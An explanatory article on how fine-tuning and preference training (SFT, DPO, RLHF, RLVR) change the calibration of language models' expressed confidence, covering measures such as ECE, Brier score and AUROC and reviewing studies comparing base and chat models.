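# How fine-tuning and preference training change what language models express about their own uncertainty

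## How chat models are trained and how calibration is measured

A large language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training on trillions of tokens produces a *base model*, which can continue a text but has no particular tendency to answer questions. Developers then train the model further until it follows instructions and holds a conversation. This *post-training* changes both the content of the model's answers and how much doubt they express. A chat model can express uncertainty in the probabilities it assigns to tokens, in a number such as "80% sure", or in a *hedge* such as "I think" or "possibly". *Calibration* is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. When a calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, 70% of them are right.

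Accuracy scores do not measure calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) compares two models that are each right 90% of the time. If only one of them has low confidence in the 10% it gets wrong, only its users know which answers to check. The paper also reviews the public documentation of nine model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and finds no calibration results, though the review is illustrative and may have missed isolated cases. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did document an effect of post-training on calibration. Most evidence on this effect therefore comes from outside researchers, who largely study models whose weights anyone can download.

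### From predicting text to answering questions

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, using a three-step method that later developers adapted. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labelers. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the model trained on about 13,000 prompts paired with answers that labelers had written as demonstrations. The objective was still to raise the probability of each next token, but the tokens now came from good answers instead of web pages. The loss on held-out demonstrations stopped improving after one pass through the data, but the developers made 16 passes because labelers preferred the results. That loss measures the quality of the model's probabilities, so already at this step OpenAI accepted worse probabilities to get text that people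 liked better.

Labelers next ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. A separate network, the *reward model*, learned from these comparisons to score answers so that the difference between two scores predicts the odds that a labeler prefers one answer to the other. Labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which limits how precise the scores can be. In the last step, the fine-tuned model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifted the fine-tuned model towards high-scoring answers. A penalty kept its token probabilities close to those of the SFT model. Learning a reward model from human comparisons and then training against it is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

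Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, it made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% versus 41%). It still sometimes gave long, hedging answers to simple questions. The labelers' checklist had an entry for *hallucination*, a false statement presented as fact, but none for whether an answer expressed the right amount of confidence.

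*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a more recent version of the recipe, including the training data and intermediate checkpoints. Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B, a chat model from the Allen Institute for AI with 32 billion parameters, was first trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens from web crawls, academic papers and similar sources. A shorter "midtraining" stage followed, using text chosen for mathematics, code and question answering. The developers deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in this stage. When a present-day base model is compared with a chat model, the base model has therefore already been trained on some text in the format of a chat assistant.

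The SFT stage used about 2.15 million prompts. Other language models, including GPT-4.1, wrote many of the answers, so much of the tone that the new model imitates, including how doubtful or confident it sounds, comes from older models. The next stage was *preference optimisation*, which trains a model towards the preferred answer in pairwise comparisons. RLHF is one form of it. The Olmo team used another, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the language model without a separate reward model to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

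The preferences in the roughly 260,000 DPO examples also differ in kind from InstructGPT's. For many pairs, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one. For others, a language model judged the answers. Ettinger and colleagues tested the effect of this pairing on a smaller reasoning model. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone lowered its average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, whereas DPO on the same answers paired with the poor ones raised it from 70.3 to 72.9. "Preference" here mostly reflects a gap in ability between two models, so any effect on confidence may have a different cause than in training on human ratings.

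The last stage was *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). *Tülu 3* (2024), an earlier open recipe, introduced the name. An automatic check replaces the reward model. In mathematics, a program compares the final answer with a reference and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. In coding, the reward depends on whether the program passes a set of tests. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If five of eight answers are right, each right answer gets 1 − 0.625 = 0.375 and each wrong one gets −0.625. Training then makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all the answers earn the same reward, these differences are zero, and the algorithm discards the group. Unlike InstructGPT's training, this algorithm has no penalty for drifting from the starting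 model's probabilities.

The name RLVR is a little too clean for what developers do under it. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines the method by its deterministic, rule-based verifier, yet for open-ended chat prompts the Olmo team had another language model grade the answers between 0 and 1. The scores after each stage show how differently the stages act:

| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
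|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| PopQA (recall of facts) | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
| AlpacaEval (chat answers as a model judge rates them) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |

None of these benchmarks depends on the model's confidence, so a developer who chooses checkpoints by their scores cannot tell whether calibration has changed.

The order of the stages also varies, so a finding about "the effect of SFT" describes SFT at one point in one recipe. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) calls SFT followed by reinforcement learning and "on-policy distillation" the standard paradigm. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes text and a teacher model supplies target probabilities for each token, so the student presumably learns some of the teacher's confidence as well as its skill. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) places distillation before reinforcement learning, and then optimises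 reward models, verifiers and signals of task success together. *K2-Horizon* (2026) puts SFT last for its largest model. It trains five specialists by reinforcement learning, one of them for following instructions and for *abstention* (declining to answer, for example with "I don't know"), and merges their weights before the final fine-tuning.

### Calibration and its measures

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, give the formal definition. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value *p* between 0 and 1,

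$$P(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p.$$

The idea of calibration is older than neural networks. Meteorologists called it validity or reliability, and asked whether it rained on 80% of the days when a forecaster gave an 80% chance of rain. Machine learning researchers took it up more widely after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that newer image and text classifiers were worse calibrated than older ones, even though they made fewer errors. The paper also recommended a simple fix, *temperature scaling*, which divides the network's raw scores by one constant before they are converted to probabilities. This changes the confidence but keeps the candidate answers in the same order, so the top answer and the accuracy stay the same.

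No finite test can check the definition at every value of *p*. Researchers instead sort answers into bins of similar confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each. A *reliability diagram* plots accuracy against confidence, bin by bin. Perfect calibration lies on the diagonal. Points below it mean *overconfidence*, confidence that is higher on average than accuracy, and points above it mean underconfidence. The diagram usually omits how many answers each bin holds, so a dramatic point may rest on a handful of cases. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) takes the size of the bins into account:

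$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *N* is the number of answers, *M* is the number of bins, |*B*ₘ| is the number of answers in bin *m*, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 50 with 90% confidence and 50 with 60% confidence. It gets 35 of the first group right, so its accuracy there is 70%, a gap of 0.20. It gets 30 of the second group right, so its accuracy there is 60% and there is no gap. Each group holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. The model's average confidence is 75% and its overall accuracy is 65%, so it is overconfident by 10 points.

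ECE and overconfidence are equal in this example, but they can differ. If 40 of the 60%-confidence answers had been right, average confidence and accuracy would both be 75%, so there would be no overconfidence overall. The ECE would still be 0.20, because each group would be off by 0.20 in opposite directions. With one wide bin for all 100 answers, however, these errors would cancel and the ECE would be zero. The choice of bins can therefore change the ECE substantially, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that papers rarely justify their choice.

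A more basic weakness of ECE is that it does not measure *discrimination*, which is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of a model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC does not measure calibration, so a model that raises every confidence by the same amount keeps the same AUROC, however overconfident it becomes.

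The *Brier score*, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, responds to both qualities. It is the mean squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

The measures come apart when different confidence reports accompany the same 100 answers, 65 of them right:

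| Reported confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on one half, 60% on the other (the example above) | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.555 |
| 70% on one half, 60% on the other | 0 | 0.225 | 0.555 |
| 65% on every answer | 0 | 0.228 | 0.5 |
| 100% on each right answer, 0% on each wrong one | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Lowering 90% to 70% fixes the calibration without changing how the answers rank by confidence. Reporting 65% for every answer also gives an ECE of zero, and a better Brier score than the overconfident original, although it does not distinguish likely correct answers from less likely ones. The Brier score alone therefore cannot show whether a model improved because its confidence became better calibrated or because it became better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

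What recommends the Brier score is that it is a *proper scoring rule*: its expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probability. If an answer has a probability *q* of being right and the model reports *p*, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is smallest at *p* = *q*. Not every reasonable-looking score has this property. Under the plain distance between report and outcome, the expected penalty is *q*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *q*)*p*, and for any *q* above one half the best report is 100%. A model that trained against such a score would learn to exaggerate. The logarithmic loss that developers use in pre-training and SFT is proper, whereas a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one takes no account of reported confidence at all.

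### Three ways of reading confidence

All these measures need a confidence value for each answer, which researchers can get from a language model in several ways. *Token confidence* comes from the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of its answer. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can use the probability of the letter A, B, C or D. For a longer answer, the natural choice is the product of the token probabilities, but this shrinks with length, so three tokens at 0.9 each give 0.73. Many researchers correct for length by taking the geometric mean, which is 0.9 in this example, so the choice of formula can change which bin an answer falls into. In a related method, P(True), researchers show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is right, and use the probability of the token "true". This is the probability of a judgement about the answer, rather than of the answer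 itself.

*Sampling confidence* is the share of repeated answers that agree. It depends on the token probabilities because the samples are drawn from them, but it can group different wordings of the same answer together. It also needs no access to the model's internals. However, the samples can agree on a wrong answer. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models from different families the same 100 trivia questions and drew three extra answers to each. All three extra answers repeated the mistake in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight.

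*Stated confidence* is the confidence a model writes out, as a number or a phrase. When a model writes "Confidence: 80%", it picks the token "80" from a distribution over possible numbers, and *ConfTuner* (2025) trains this distribution directly. The number reflects more than the answer's token probabilities. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examined a model's internal activations at the line break just after its answer. At the most informative layer, these activations explained 38% of the variance in stated confidence beyond what summaries of the token probabilities could explain.

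How confidence is measured can matter more than which model is tested. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured confidence in every option of the multiple-choice questions in MMLU, an exam that covers 57 subjects. For the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B, the ECE was 0.11 using either the probabilities of the option letters or P(True), but 0.41 using stated percentages and 0.45 using a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". The model had to rate each of the four options in turn, and three of them were wrong, so a model that writes "90%" after every option would have a large error.

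The evidence on discrimination is mixed. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small chat models state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong, while the spread of their token probabilities separates right from wrong answers much better. Meyer and colleagues found that stated confidence separated them well in their two models, with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94, compared with 0.77 and 0.79 for agreement among samples. These figures are rough because each model made only eight or nine errors. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that whether stated or token confidence appears better can depend on the measurement method, even when the answers stay the same.

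Fine-tuning can change one of these measures of confidence without changing another, because each depends on different predictions of the same network. Suppose a model gives the answer "Canberra" a probability of 0.7 and writes "70%" when asked how sure it is. Training that rewards "Canberra" may push the answer's probability to 0.95, which also raises token and sampling confidence. The stated figure depends on which number the model predicts after the words "how sure are you?", so if the training data contain no such exchanges, training doesn't directly push that figure up. Conversely, fine-tuning on examples that end in a well-chosen percentage can change the stated figure with little effect on the answer's probability. However, all the predictions share the same weights, so changing one measure may still change the others.

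The effect of training on expressed uncertainty also depends on the source of the reward. Human raters, and reward models trained to imitate them, judge only the finished text, so their scores can directly favour or penalise a hedge. Any change in token confidence is a side effect of making the favoured text more likely. If the correct answer is 42, a verifier that compares only the final answer with a reference gives "certainly 42" and "possibly 42" the same reward. Training on that reward raises the probability of 42 without directly encouraging or discouraging the hedge.

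## Why models are calibrated before fine-tuning

Pre-training scores the model's predictions against the training text, without a rater or verifier. At each position, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that followed. The average of these penalties is the *cross-entropy loss*, which is the logarithmic loss mentioned above. Because this loss is a proper scoring rule, it directly trains the model to assign accurate probabilities.

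Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 70% on many questions, but only 60% of those answers are right. Counting only whether the text continues with that answer or with something else, the average loss is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.696. With a probability of 60% it would be 0.673. In general, if answers are right with frequency *q* and the model reports *p*, the avoidable part of the loss is

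$$q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p},$$

which is zero only when *p* = *q*. Overconfidence and underconfidence therefore both cost something, and a simple rule ("wherever the probability was 70%, make it 60%") would remove the cost.

Training on a proper loss does not always produce calibration. The best possible predictor outputs the true probabilities, but real models never match it. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample using logistic regression, a simple classifier. One class of points is spread evenly between −3 and 1, the other between −1 and 3. The true probability of the second class is therefore 0% below −1, 50% between −1 and 1, and 100% above 1. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, so it is badly calibrated even at its lowest possible loss. Always predicting 50% would be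 perfectly calibrated here, but it would not help tell the classes apart.

Błasiok and colleagues prove that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no re-mapping of its outputs lowers its expected loss. If events given a 70% probability happen 70% of the time, replacing 70% with any other number raises the expected loss, because the loss is proper. If they happen at a different rate, replacing 70% with that rate lowers it. A calibrated predictor may still be far from the best one. They also prove an approximate version, in which a small possible reduction in loss corresponds to a small calibration error. Logistic regression cannot compute the re-mapping it needs, but a deep network could do so with a few extra layers. A deep network trained until no re-mapping this simple would lower its loss should therefore be close to calibrated.

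For a model to be calibrated on new data, recalibrating its probabilities must not lower its loss on that data, not just on the training data. This may explain why the image classifiers in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* were so poorly calibrated. Their developers trained them to fit small datasets almost perfectly, and often continued as long as classification errors fell, even if the loss on new images was rising. Developers of language models track the loss on unseen text and stop training before it rises. Their datasets are also so large that training loss and test loss are nearly the same.

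### Calibration at the level of meaning

This accounts for calibrated probabilities of single tokens, but an answer in free text is harder. If the question is what the capital of Australia is, a model may write "Canberra", "It's Canberra" or a full sentence, and each wording takes part of the probability. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, group answers by meaning. A function *B* assigns every possible answer text *z* to question *x* to a class, and the probability of class *k* is the sum over all its wordings:

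$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z:\,B_x(z)=k} p(z \mid x).$$

The model's answer is the class with the highest probability, and its confidence is that probability. This is a form of sampling confidence, and the same definition of calibration applies.

The pre-training objective does not refer to classes of meaning, but Nakkiran and colleagues show that the argument about easy improvements still applies to them. For the questions with 70% confidence and 60% accuracy, we can multiply the probability of every wording in the top class by the same factor *c* and then rescale so that all probabilities sum to one. With *c* = 0.643, 70% becomes 60%, and the average loss falls by about 0.023 per question, as before. Their central theorem is that a model is perfectly calibrated on its top answers if and only if no adjustment of this kind, with a factor that depends only on the confidence, lowers its loss.

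A language model, however, writes one token at a time, so it would have to spread this adjustment over its next-token probabilities. Let *g*(*t*) be the probability that the finished answer will fall in the top class if the next token is *t*. The adjusted probability of *t* is then

$$p'(t) \propto p(t)\,\bigl[1 + (c-1)\,g(t)\bigr].$$

Suppose the top class is "Canberra", at 70%. An answer that opens with "Canberra" is certain to be in that class, so *g* = 1 and the factor is 0.643. If the answer opens with "Sydney", *g* = 0 and the factor is 1. If it opens with "It's", the chance that it will be in the top class is still 70%, so *g* = 0.7 and the factor is 0.75. After rescaling, "Canberra" is less likely, "Sydney" is more likely, and the probability of "It's" is unchanged. The model can make the correction after "It's", when it chooses the name.

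The formula depends on *g*, so the model must be able to predict, before it starts to write, how its answers will be distributed over the possible meanings. It does not need to know which answer is correct. This prediction seems easy for a question about a capital city, but it may be impossible for a long arithmetic problem, because the model has to work through the steps before it can tell what answer they produce.

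The links in this argument have different standing:

| Link | Standing |
|---|---|
| Calibration on top answers is equivalent to the absence of a loss-reducing adjustment | Proved, including an approximate version |
| If the model can predict its own answers, the adjustment is easy to learn | Partly proved: a small circuit can compute it, but training might not find that circuit |
| Pre-training leaves no easily learned improvement unused | Assumed, with a theorem about slightly larger networks as partial support |

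Strictly, the argument covers only questions from the model's training distribution. Nobody pre-trains a model on trivia questions alone, so Nakkiran and colleagues have to assume that a large and varied training set makes a model behave as if it had been trained only on such questions. They also do not claim that the probabilities of all the less likely answers are calibrated, because that would require a set of adjustments too large to learn.

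### Testing the explanation

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on base and chat models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from four datasets: GSM8K (school mathematics), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition mathematics), TriviaQA, and SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that its makers selected to be hard for GPT models. Five solved examples in each prompt showed the model whether to answer briefly, in a sentence or, for mathematics only, with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question directly from the model's probabilities. Text-matching rules or another language model then extracted the core of each answer and grouped equivalent ones. The researchers measured calibration error with a smoothed version of ECE.

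The argument leads to three predictions. Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. Training on something other than cross-entropy, such as human preferences or verifiable rewards, can break this calibration. Step-by-step reasoning can also break it, because the model usually cannot predict its final answer before it starts reasoning.

| Model and style of answer | Does the argument predict calibration? | Result |
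|---|---|---|
| Base, short answer or one sentence | Yes | Nearly all well calibrated |
| Base, step-by-step reasoning | No | Underconfident |
| Chat, short answer or one sentence | No | Often miscalibrated, typically overconfident |
| Chat, step-by-step reasoning | No | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

The result in the first row is the most impressive because the argument led to a definite prediction that could easily have been wrong. Even base models with less than a billion parameters were well calibrated, and more accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Calibration was about as good for full sentences, where the researchers deliberately varied the phrasing of the examples, as for single words. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), which compares the base and chat versions of Llama 2, provides some independent support. Rewording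 the questions did little to improve the base version's calibration, which suggests that it was already good on each wording. The chat version's answers depended more on how the question was worded.

The other rows are weaker evidence for the mechanism because "No" in the table means only that the argument gives no reason to expect calibration. The argument does not predict that a chat model will be miscalibrated, or in which direction, so the overconfidence needs a separate explanation. Nakkiran and colleagues think it is to be expected from training that maximises a reward.

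One comparison tested the calibration of the base Mistral-7B model, a version after SFT on instructions, and a version after both SFT and DPO. The base and SFT models were better calibrated, while the DPO model was significantly miscalibrated. This fits the argument, since SFT keeps the cross-entropy loss and DPO does not. However, all three models share one 7-billion-parameter base, and the result could depend on the training data as well as the objective.

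Base models that reason step by step are underconfident partly because of how the test counts a right answer. On GSM8K, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always correct, but it often had only a weak plurality. If 30 chains of reasoning reach the correct answer and the other 20 make various slips, the vote picks the right answer with a confidence of 60%. If this happened on every problem, accuracy would be 100%, but a single sample would be right only 60% of the time, so the confidence would be too low for the vote but about right for a single answer.

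Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the supposed cause directly. For each of five Qwen2.5 base models, they trained a low-rank adapter (a small add-on that leaves the original weights fixed) to predict the model's final answers from the question alone. When the model reasoned step by step, the adapter had to predict the final answer without going through the reasoning. Testing each model with three styles of answer on GSM8K gave 15 cases. Calibration tended to be worse where the adapter's predictions were further from the model's actual distribution of answers. This probe doesn't require correct answers, so in principle it could help detect poor calibration on questions that have no answer key. But the cases with large errors were the five with step-by-step reasoning and the smallest model answering in sentences. The correlation therefore comes largely from the difference between reasoning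 and direct answers, in one model family and on one dataset.

### Earlier evidence from Anthropic's models

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an influential early study from Anthropic, found that base models can be well calibrated. It tested four models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, mainly before any fine-tuning. On multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, the probabilities that the largest model assigned to the option letters matched its accuracy well. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included solved examples.

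The growth with size may not conflict with the later finding that small base models are calibrated too, because the two studies measured different things. Choosing an option by its letter requires the model to handle a particular format, and Kadavath and colleagues found that format affected calibration. Calibration was worse when the model had to write out an option in full instead of giving its letter. Replacing one of the options with "none of the above" reduced both accuracy and calibration, because even the largest model chose it too rarely. Small models may be worse at handling the format, but neither study tests this.

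A model that is calibrated when choosing among listed options may not be calibrated when judging a single answer, so Kadavath and colleagues also measured P(True), the probability the model assigns to a proposed answer being true. On a mixture of right and wrong options from existing tests, the 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident. Judging its own answers was harder, and without solved examples, P(True) stayed near 50% and was poorly calibrated. Twenty examples made it reasonably calibrated, and showing the model five of its own attempts at the question helped further, especially when answers were short. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were then much more accurate than the model's answers overall.

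P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the model's estimate of the probability that it will answer a question correctly, made before it proposes any answer. Producing this estimate did require fine-tuning. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, graded them, and trained the model with an extra output to predict the share that was correct. The estimates were very well calibrated on new trivia questions. They also changed appropriately with context. For a question about which state established a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia article.

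The estimates transferred unevenly to other tasks:

| Test of P(IK), 52-billion-parameter model | AUROC / Brier score after training on trivia only | AUROC / Brier score after training on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 / 0.151 | 0.873 / 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 / 0.194 | 0.987 / 0.042 |
| Lambada (story completion) | 0.606 / 0.431 | 0.853 / 0.108 |

The four tasks were writing Python functions and the three in the table. A model trained only on trivia gave higher probabilities to arithmetic problems it could solve than to those it could not, but the probabilities were far off. On Lambada, it gave low estimates almost throughout. A model can learn to report its chances well on one kind of question and still be miscalibrated on another. A chat model from the same series, trained with RLHF, looked badly calibrated until the researchers adjusted its temperature.

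### What calibration leaves open

A model can be calibrated because it recognises which questions are hard, without detecting whether it knows the answer to a particular question. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different data. Model A's average P(IK), its estimated probability of knowing the answer, was 46% on questions that only A answered correctly and 41% on questions that only B answered correctly. Model B averaged 48% on the questions only B got right and 41% on those only A got right. The estimates therefore reflect what each model itself knows, but only slightly.

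Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, tested successive pre-training checkpoints of Olmo 3 and Marin, another open model, on the same questions from TriviaQA and the quiz show Jeopardy. Across all questions, sampling confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, with AUROCs between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then kept only questions that one checkpoint answered correctly and another did not. Both checkpoints faced the same question, so its difficulty could not explain a difference in their confidence. Confidence was higher at the checkpoint with the right answer about 63% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Another test reused an earlier checkpoint's confidence for later checkpoints, without looking at the later checkpoints' answers. This gave AUROCs above 0.8 on the full set, but exactly 0.5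 on the selected questions. Much of the models' apparent self-knowledge is therefore knowledge of which questions are hard.

Pre-training also rewards a model for matching its training text even when the text is wrong. If most people who write about a subject repeat a misconception, a model that repeats it with high confidence has a low loss. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect that base models could be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, but they did not run it. Kadavath and colleagues found that large base models were well calibrated on TruthfulQA when they could see the answer options, though seeing the options may remove much of the difficulty.

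The explanation also applies only to the probabilities a model assigns to answers, not to the percentages it would write down to express its confidence. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues found that pre-training checkpoints did poorly at stating their confidence without fine-tuning, so they left stated confidence out of their main tests.

Calibration can also fail when a model generates long texts. During pre-training a model continues text that people wrote, but when it generates an answer it continues its own. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) reported that the *entropy* of GPT-2's predictions, a measure of how widely they spread over possible tokens, rises as the model writes. In a calibrated model, entropy should stay equal to the average loss on human text. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, found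 the same rise in newer base models with up to 72 billion parameters. They suggest that the model eventually produces a rare token, which leaves it with an unfamiliar context and makes its next predictions even less certain.

Larger models have nearly the same problem. At the rate Cao and colleagues consider typical for ordinary text, cutting the error by a factor of ten would take ten billion times as much data. The error fell faster for code. Short answers allow little of this drift, so these results are compatible with good calibration on trivia questions. Instruction-tuned versions of the models had lower entropy, which helps keep long answers coherent, but they had higher loss on human text. In the largest tuned models, entropy had become too low.

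## How calibration changes from one training stage to the next

The best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration is a pair of reliability diagrams in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI tested GPT-4 on the same subset of MMLU before and after post-training, and took each version's confidence from the probabilities it gave the letters A, B, C and D. The base model's points lie almost exactly on the diagonal, with an ECE of 0.007. After RLHF the ECE was 0.074, about ten times as high. A loss of ability probably doesn't explain the increase, because the two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of a separate set of exams.

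Both values look small partly because the diagrams cover all four options of every question. If the four probabilities sum to 1, the average confidence is always 25%, which is also the share of options that are right, so too much confidence in one letter must be balanced by too little in the others. Suppose a model gives its top letter 90% and each other letter 3.3%, but the top letter is right only 70% of the time and each of the others 10%. Confidence then differs from accuracy by 0.20 for the top letter and 0.067 for each of the others. The ECE is 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.067 = 0.10, half of what it would be if only the top letter counted. If GPT-4's errors follow this pattern, its ECE of 0.074 corresponds to roughly 0.15 on the answers it would choose.

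OpenAI withheld most of what would help explain the change, including the model's size and architecture, training compute, dataset construction and details of the training method. It named RLHF as the fine-tuning method but gave no calibration result for a version with SFT alone, so the figure doesn't show which stage worsened calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense nevertheless cite this result for the general claim that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration. Researchers have since tested that claim on open models, with less uniform results.

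### When the verdict depends on the measurement

In *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, Oh and Hwang (2024) compared base and post-trained versions of seven open models, from OLMo 7B to Qwen2 72B, on five multiple-choice benchmarks. They also varied how they calculated confidence. One method uses the probability of the option's letter. The others treat the option's full text as a continuation of the question and either add up the model's scores for its tokens or take only the lowest score. Using the lowest score is meant to help distinguish near-identical options, such as 2.2 × 10¹¹ kg and 2.2 × 10¹⁴ kg.

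With summed scores, the ECE fell after post-training in several cases, including OLMo 7B and Qwen 72B on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues. Oh and Hwang then used *static calibration error* (SCE), which takes into account the confidence in every option instead of only the top one. In those same cases, the SCE rose or hardly changed. With the lowest token score, the SCE fell by 1% to 6% for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on two benchmarks, but with letter probabilities it rose for every model on every task.

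Oh and Hwang call this combination the strictest and conclude that post-training does harm calibration. They have some reason to prefer it, since SCE uses more of the model's predictions and letters do not overlap the way option texts do. But they chose SCE after seeing that it rose consistently with summed scores, which is a poor reason to prefer a measure when the question is whether calibration gets worse. Their more useful finding may be that, with letter probabilities, the models ranked in nearly the same order of harm on every benchmark, with OLMo 7B always changing most and Qwen2 72B least. The models have similar architectures, so Oh and Hwang attribute the ranking to differences in post-training data and algorithms.

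Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) report the opposite effect in one large study, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*. They compared base and post-trained Qwen3 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. They measured uncertainty using token confidence, stated percentages, and a second model's rating of the hedges in each answer. The post-trained versions had lower ECE and higher AUROC at every size by all three methods.

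The design favours the post-trained models, however. Tao and colleagues prompted models for brief reasoning, an answer, a number and suitable hedges in a fixed format, and excluded outputs that deviated from it. Base models have had little training on such requests. Tao and colleagues also averaged token confidence over the whole response, including the reasoning, and Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models are miscalibrated when they reason before answering. The result is therefore good evidence that post-training helps a model report its confidence on request, but weaker evidence about the model's underlying probabilities.

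### Separating the weights from the chat format

When researchers compare a base model with a chat model, the two usually differ in both their weights and their input format. The chat model normally receives its input in a *chat template*, a fixed format with markers that label each turn as the user's or the assistant's. To separate the effects of weights and format, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave MMLU questions to the base and post-trained versions of six models, one small and one large from each of the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. Both versions received each question in the same plain prompt, and the post-trained version then received it again inside its chat template.

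With letter probabilities, post-training raised the average ECE by 13 percentage points, and the template added almost 3 more. The same comparison with confidence that the models had to report about each option gave the same ordering of averages:

| Average ECE over six models | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the option's letter | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
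| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Verbal scale | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Accuracy rose by 3.7 points with post-training and by another 1.1 with the template, so lower accuracy cannot explain the worse calibration. The change in weights also had a more consistent effect than the template, which lowered the ECE for P(True) in three of the six models.

Individual models varied widely around these averages. With the plain prompt and letter probabilities, post-training raised the ECE by 2 points in Llama 3.1 70B and by 32 in Gemma 3 4B, with a median rise of just under 10 points. In each family, the ECE rose more in the smaller model. It rose from 0.04 to 0.24 in Qwen3 4B, although Tao and colleagues found an improvement in the same model family. The two studies used different questions and prompts and treated reasoning differently, and generalizing from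 either one alone would be misleading.

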